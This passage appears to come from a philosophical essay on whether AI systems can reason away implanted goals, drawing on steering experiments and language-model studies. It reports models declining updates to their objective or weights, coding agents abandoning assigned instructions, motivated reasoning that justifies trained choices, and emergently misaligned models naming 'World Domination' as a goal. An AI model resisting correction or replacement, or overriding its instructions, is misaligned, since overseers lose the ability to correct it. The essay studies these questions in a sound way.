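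The researchers chose a spot in the maze and changed only the matching activation in one channel, setting it to +5.5. Without any retraining, the network often went towards that spot and ignored the real cheese. They measured success by averaging the probability of each move along the direct path to the target. Across all the open squares of mazes 13 squares wide, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it that the researchers did not find.

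This edit may have given the network a new goal, but the channels carry the location of the cheese, so we could equally say that the edit gave it a false belief about where the cheese was. We could tell the difference in a person, because someone who had only been misled would be disappointed to reach an empty square and would turn round if a friend pointed to the cheese. The network does nothing comparable. It turns a picture of the maze into probabilities for the next move, and reaching an empty square does not redirect it as long as the researchers keep the edit in place.

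No part of this process evaluates whether the target is worth reaching. The network's goal is therefore immune to reasoning, but only in the way a thermostat's setting is, because neither system can reason about its goal. The edited network sometimes went somewhere else because the edit had failed to control it, not because it had reconsidered its goal.

### A language model that wants to sell vacuum cleaners

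A language model can at least write out arguments about what to aim at. Suppose that engineers successfully train one to promote a certain vacuum cleaner as a final goal, rather than as a way to please its owners or help customers. They leave its other dispositions unchanged, including honesty. Williams's motivational set contains anything that can move an agent, so if honesty affects what the model does, the model can reason from it.

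Honesty is a realistic choice for this example. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Every model stated honesty as a value in at least five of its nine runs, and the same was true of clarity and curiosity. But a model can keep stating a value without acting on it, so the result shows only that honesty is a stable part of how these models describe themselves.

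In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams allows that people can lose a motive by correcting a false belief, by weighing the motive against others, or by imagining more fully what it involves. The model could try all three.

The model might begin by checking its beliefs. Perhaps the engineers trained it on thousands of invented articles claiming that this vacuum cleaner lasts twice as long as any other. If the model promotes the vacuum cleaner for that reason, genuine test results could lead it to stop. A defender of the argument will say that promoting it was then never a final goal, since the model's real goal was for people to have durable vacuum cleaners. This is fair, but the engineers might not know which kind of goal they had implanted, because either would produce the same sales talk.

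Even when a goal rests on a false belief, the training that produced the belief may make it hard to correct. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models that had learned false facts from invented documents rated such documents as more realistic than the original model did. The paper also suggests that advanced models can recognise the documents as synthetic when asked to think about it. So a model that had not been trained on the documents might spot the mistake more easily than one that had.

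If the goal is final, correcting the model's beliefs will not remove it, but the goal may still conflict with honesty. Suppose a customer with a small flat asks which vacuum cleaner would suit her best, and the model knows that a rival's would. It may be able to serve both motives by recommending the rival's machine and adding, truthfully, that its own is excellent on thick carpets. If it can't, it has to consider which motive matters more. Suppose it puts honesty first and the customer buys from the rival. The model has acted against its implanted goal but still has it, and will go back to promoting its own machine when the next customer has thick carpets.

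*Will AI be able to rethink its goals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the similar example of a system that writes personalised advertisements. The system will have to check that its advertisements obey the laws on honest advertising, and this check must be able to stop it from pursuing its main goal. That is a good reason to build systems that can deliberate about their goals. But a system that blocks an advertisement for being dishonest has not concluded that advertising is a mistaken aim.

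The model would need a more general objection to have a reason to drop its goal altogether. It might notice that wanting to sell the machine makes it slant its comparisons even when it tries to be fair. Like Schmidtz's case against Bob's drug habit, this objection concerns only the effects of having the goal. The objection would fail if the model could want to sell vacuum cleaners and still compare them fairly.

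If the model's wish to sell were stronger than its wish to be honest, the same deliberation might lead it to conclude that honesty was losing it too many sales and to look for a way to get rid of its honesty instead. Williams gives honesty no special authority here, and the engineers may be able to decide which motive is stronger. So even if the model can reason about whether to keep an implanted goal, it may decide to keep it.

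Finally, the model might imagine the results of its work. It could describe a customer who spends her last £300 on a machine she does not need and then has to borrow money for food. A human salesman who thought about her for long enough might stop wanting to sell. Williams would count this as deliberation, at least if the change came from a better grasp of what he was doing.

A language model can easily write such a scene, but writing it may not change what the model does. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values in models' written reasoning with those in their final replies. OpenAI's GPT-4o often mentioned power or achievement in its reasoning but took no position on them in its reply. Values that concern other people carried over more reliably. Still, finding a value in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the value guided its reply, let alone that the model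 has given up a goal.

Any change might also last only for one conversation. Unless the model has some form of memory, or its developers train it on what it wrote, it will begin the next conversation with the goal the engineers gave it, however many times it has already reached a sound conclusion about vacuum cleaners.

### When trained values meet an assigned goal

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model's trained values conflict with an instruction. The researchers gave three models a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction was to write passwords directly into a program because this made testing convenient, although it is insecure. Each model then worked through 12 programming tasks. In some versions of the experiment, the program's code included comments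 with arguments against the instruction. The researchers repeated every version ten times.

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, showed the clearest effect. When it was instructed to put speed before security but the comments favoured security, it broke the instruction increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task. It almost never broke an instruction to protect security, even when the comments favoured speed. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave way similarly when the comments favoured security over convenience or privacy over usefulness. But xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned an instruction to protect people's privacy in response to comments that removing personal details made the data less useful.

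These results weaken the assumption that a model's other values won't oppose a new goal, but they don't show a model reasoning its way out of a final goal. The goals came from written instructions, which the models may have followed only because they generally do as they are told. Not all the comments were arguments about what is worth doing. One announced that auditors had objected and that the practice must stop immediately. A model could reasonably conclude from this that its employers had changed their minds, in which case it would be correcting a belief about its instructions.

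The evidence on trained objectives is less encouraging. According to *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), researchers trained models towards one kind of choice, then gave them written principles against it. The models increasingly produced reasoning that justified the trained choice. A model trained to sell vacuum cleaners might likewise use its reasoning skill to argue that each sale was honest.

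### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Suppose the model learns that it wants to promote the vacuum cleaner because the manufacturer paid the engineers to make it want this. Many people would expect the discovery to weaken its commitment. A person who learned something similar about herself would probably feel used.

But the model's honesty came from training too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company wants its model Claude to have, and says that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write training material for later versions. If coming from training were enough to discredit a goal, it would discredit honesty too, and the model would have no basis for criticising the goal of selling vacuum cleaners. People are in much the same position, since nobody chose the first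 things they cared about.

Anyone who thinks the manufacturer's payment matters must therefore say how it differs from other causes. One answer is that the payment had nothing to do with whether the vacuum cleaner was worth promoting. This seems relevant, but how much it matters depends on what sort of attitude the goal is. Suppose a man finds out that he supports his football club only because an uncle once gave him its scarf. He can ignore this, because he never thought the club had earned his loyalty. But if a woman admires a charity because she thinks it does more good than any other, and she finds out that it paid her teacher to praise it, she should look at the evidence again.

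On the instrumentalist's view, the model's goal is like the man's loyalty. It includes no claim about the merits of the vacuum cleaner, so learning what caused it does not discredit it. If Quinn is right that wanting something for a reason involves seeing something good in it, the goal may be more like the woman's admiration, and the model should stop trusting its impression that the vacuum cleaner is worth promoting. Even then, the model would not have shown that the impression was wrong, because the vacuum cleaner, like the charity, may still be excellent.

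The model might also have another motive that makes the goal's origin matter. If it cares about its customers' trust and learns that the manufacturer meant to exploit that trust, it has a new reason to resist the goal. A model that did not mind being used could learn the same facts and keep pursuing the goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that an agent clever enough to understand that people can take away its goal can also understand that people gave it the goal. But whether this affects its decisions depends on the form of the goal. The knowledge would not change the decisions of a system that simply maximises some quantity. Engineers could instead design a system to treat its objective as unknown and work it out from what people do. Such a system could treat the manufacturer's payment as evidence that it had been given the wrong objective. According to the paper, current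 post-training methods for language models do not build in this kind of uncertainty.

### Models that identify with their goals

People often cling to a goal because they have come to see it as part of who they are. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether something similar happens when a language model learns to say that it is its goal.

The researchers trained five models on short questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model was taught that it was its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model responds. Another was taught that it was its objective, and would end when no system pursued that objective any more. Other versions were taught to identify with a running process, a family of models or a set of preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 exchanges, and the researchers removed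 any that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

Hao and Ho then told each model that it was checking records for some service and that a proposed update would replace its objective with another. Either objective would meet the team's requirements. The model had to approve or decline the update and briefly explain its decision. On average, the models that identified with their objective declined 8 percentage points more often than the original models. When the proposal would replace a model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones, the models that identified with their weights declined 45 points more often.

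When Hao and Ho asked which features of the present system a second one should keep, the models that identified with their objective ranked it first 46 points more often than the original models did, so we should not conclude that models care much less about their goals than about their weights. The comparison between goals and weights is also shaky for one of the five models, which gave a clear answer about replacing its objective in only 9 of 64 attempts before the training.

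A further result fits Bostrom's suggestion that protecting a goal may matter more to an agent than its own survival. Hao and Ho asked the models to approve their own shutdown, with an identical system taking over the work. The models that identified with their objective, which would carry on without them, approved the shutdown in 95 per cent of their decisions, compared with 47 per cent for the original models.

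All of this concerns how attached the models were to a goal, not whether they could reject one by reasoning. The models had to decide whether to let someone replace their objective. They were not asked whether their current objective was worth pursuing, and the scenario did not say what the new one would be. A model might refuse the replacement and later find a good argument against its objective, or accept the replacement without finding anything wrong with the old one. During training, the models were also told that it did not matter what their objective was or how they got it, which discouraged them from criticising it on two of the most obvious grounds.

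Testing whether a model can reject a goal through reasoning would require a different experiment. Researchers would train a model to have a particular final goal, let it think at length about whether to keep the goal, and then see whether it behaved differently in new situations. They would also have to show that the content of the arguments caused the change. If nonsense of the same length changed the model just as much, the model would not have reasoned its way to the change.

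### Asking why once too often

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, expects future language models to question their goals unprompted. He imagines a helpful and well-meaning successor to today's models collecting product reviews. After sorting the real reviews from the fake ones, it asks why it did that and answers that it wanted to judge the product. It asks why again and answers that a user requested it. Usually it will then hand over its results, but it might go on to ask why it does what users request.

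These questions resemble the ones Hume put to the man who exercises, but Herd's model may not recognise its final goal when the questions lead to it, because its goals are implicit in its weights and not written down. Neither the model nor its developers know exactly what those goals are. Misunderstanding a goal is an obstacle to achieving it, so a model trained to reason carefully about its tasks has some reason to investigate its goals.

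Herd thinks the model's conclusions are hard to predict. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or to be helpful and harmless in the way its creators intended. It might instead decide that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. When a model reasons about what its goals would imply if it were in charge of the world, it is considering a situation far from anything in its training, where even well-meant training may lead it to strange conclusions.

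The obvious reply is that being able to think about a goal doesn't mean being able to change it. People can ask why they get thirsty, and even wish that they didn't, but they cannot decide to stop being thirsty. Developers have worked hard to make models follow instructions, so this disposition may be at least as fixed in a model as any disposition is in a person. On this view, a model might misread its instructions, but it could not reason its way out of following them.

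The example of hunger strikers only partly supports this reply. Their reasoning does not stop them from being hungry, but it leads some of them to starve. If a model could act against its trained disposition as consistently as a hunger striker acts against hunger, it would hardly matter to anyone else that the disposition was still there.

Herd also doubts that training for long tasks would hold a model to its goal, because such training teaches a model to stick to whatever task it has until the task is done, but doesn't tie it to any one goal beyond that. This seems right about general-purpose assistants, but less so about the vacuum-cleaner model, whose engineers trained it towards a single goal. Experiments would need to settle how firmly such training fixes a goal, and by September 2025 Herd had found none that directly studied what happens when models reason about their goals.

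Even if Herd is right, the result may not trouble an instrumentalist. A model that thought it wanted to follow instructions, and found on reflection that it wanted something else, has corrected a belief about its goals, like Fehige's politician. The vacuum-cleaner model might also ask what counts as promoting the machine. It could decide that the best promotion is advice people can trust, or whatever gets the most machines into people's homes. Either way, it would still have the goal its engineers gave it, though they might not recognise that goal.

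### Why would a goal be sealed off?

A goal can lack support from other attitudes and still be affected by them. A father may love his son for no further reason, but his love can still conflict with his work, depend on what he thinks his son is like, and change as he gets to know him better. To claim that nothing in an edited system counts against its implanted goal is to treat that goal as isolated from the system's other beliefs and desires. Hume's chain of questions may encourage this view, because no further goal supports the last one in the chain.

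Some designs keep the goal separate from the planning. Engineers could build a paperclip maximiser with one component that counts paperclips and another that plans how to make more, and then replace the first without touching the second. The maze network doesn't separate its goal so cleanly, although it is very simple. Information about the cheese is spread across at least 11 channels, and whether the network pursues the cheese depends on how far away the cheese is.

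Heylighen argues that language models are even further from the tidy design. He says a model chooses each step towards a solution because it seems plausible in the context, not because an overall goal selects it, and that all the values the model has absorbed affect what seems plausible. If so, the wish to sell vacuum cleaners would be one influence among thousands, and honesty would affect even the model's ideas about how to sell. But a model can be influenced by honesty without reasoning from it, and Heylighen's account does not show that the model would ever consider whether to keep the goal.

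A new goal can also change the old values. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on trivia or computer code. When asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, some answered "World Domination". Training a model to sell vacuum cleaners might likewise weaken the honesty it would need to question that goal. The example above assumed that the engineers could leave honesty unchanged, but they may not be able to.

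It can even be unclear whether training has produced a goal or only a habit. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two AI researchers, considers a model trained to do research in the style of a particular scientist. One researcher thinks the training would probably just make some ideas more likely to occur to the model. The other replies that a capable model might notice after six months that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, and practise having them. If it had the scientist's style as a goal, though, it might keep the style even after finding that it hindered its research. By the same reasoning, a model that recommended one vacuum cleaner out of habit could correct itself once it noticed, because the habit served none of its goals.

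Engineers could deliberately try to stop a model's reasoning from changing its goal. This would be difficult, because the model would still have to use all its knowledge to pursue that goal. They might manage it by retraining the model whenever it began to promote the vacuum cleaner less, much as Mini and colleagues kept their edit in place at every move. The model could then conclude, from its own concern for honesty, that it ought to stop selling the vacuum cleaner, but still go on selling it. No reasoning could remove the goal, but only because the engineers kept restoring it.
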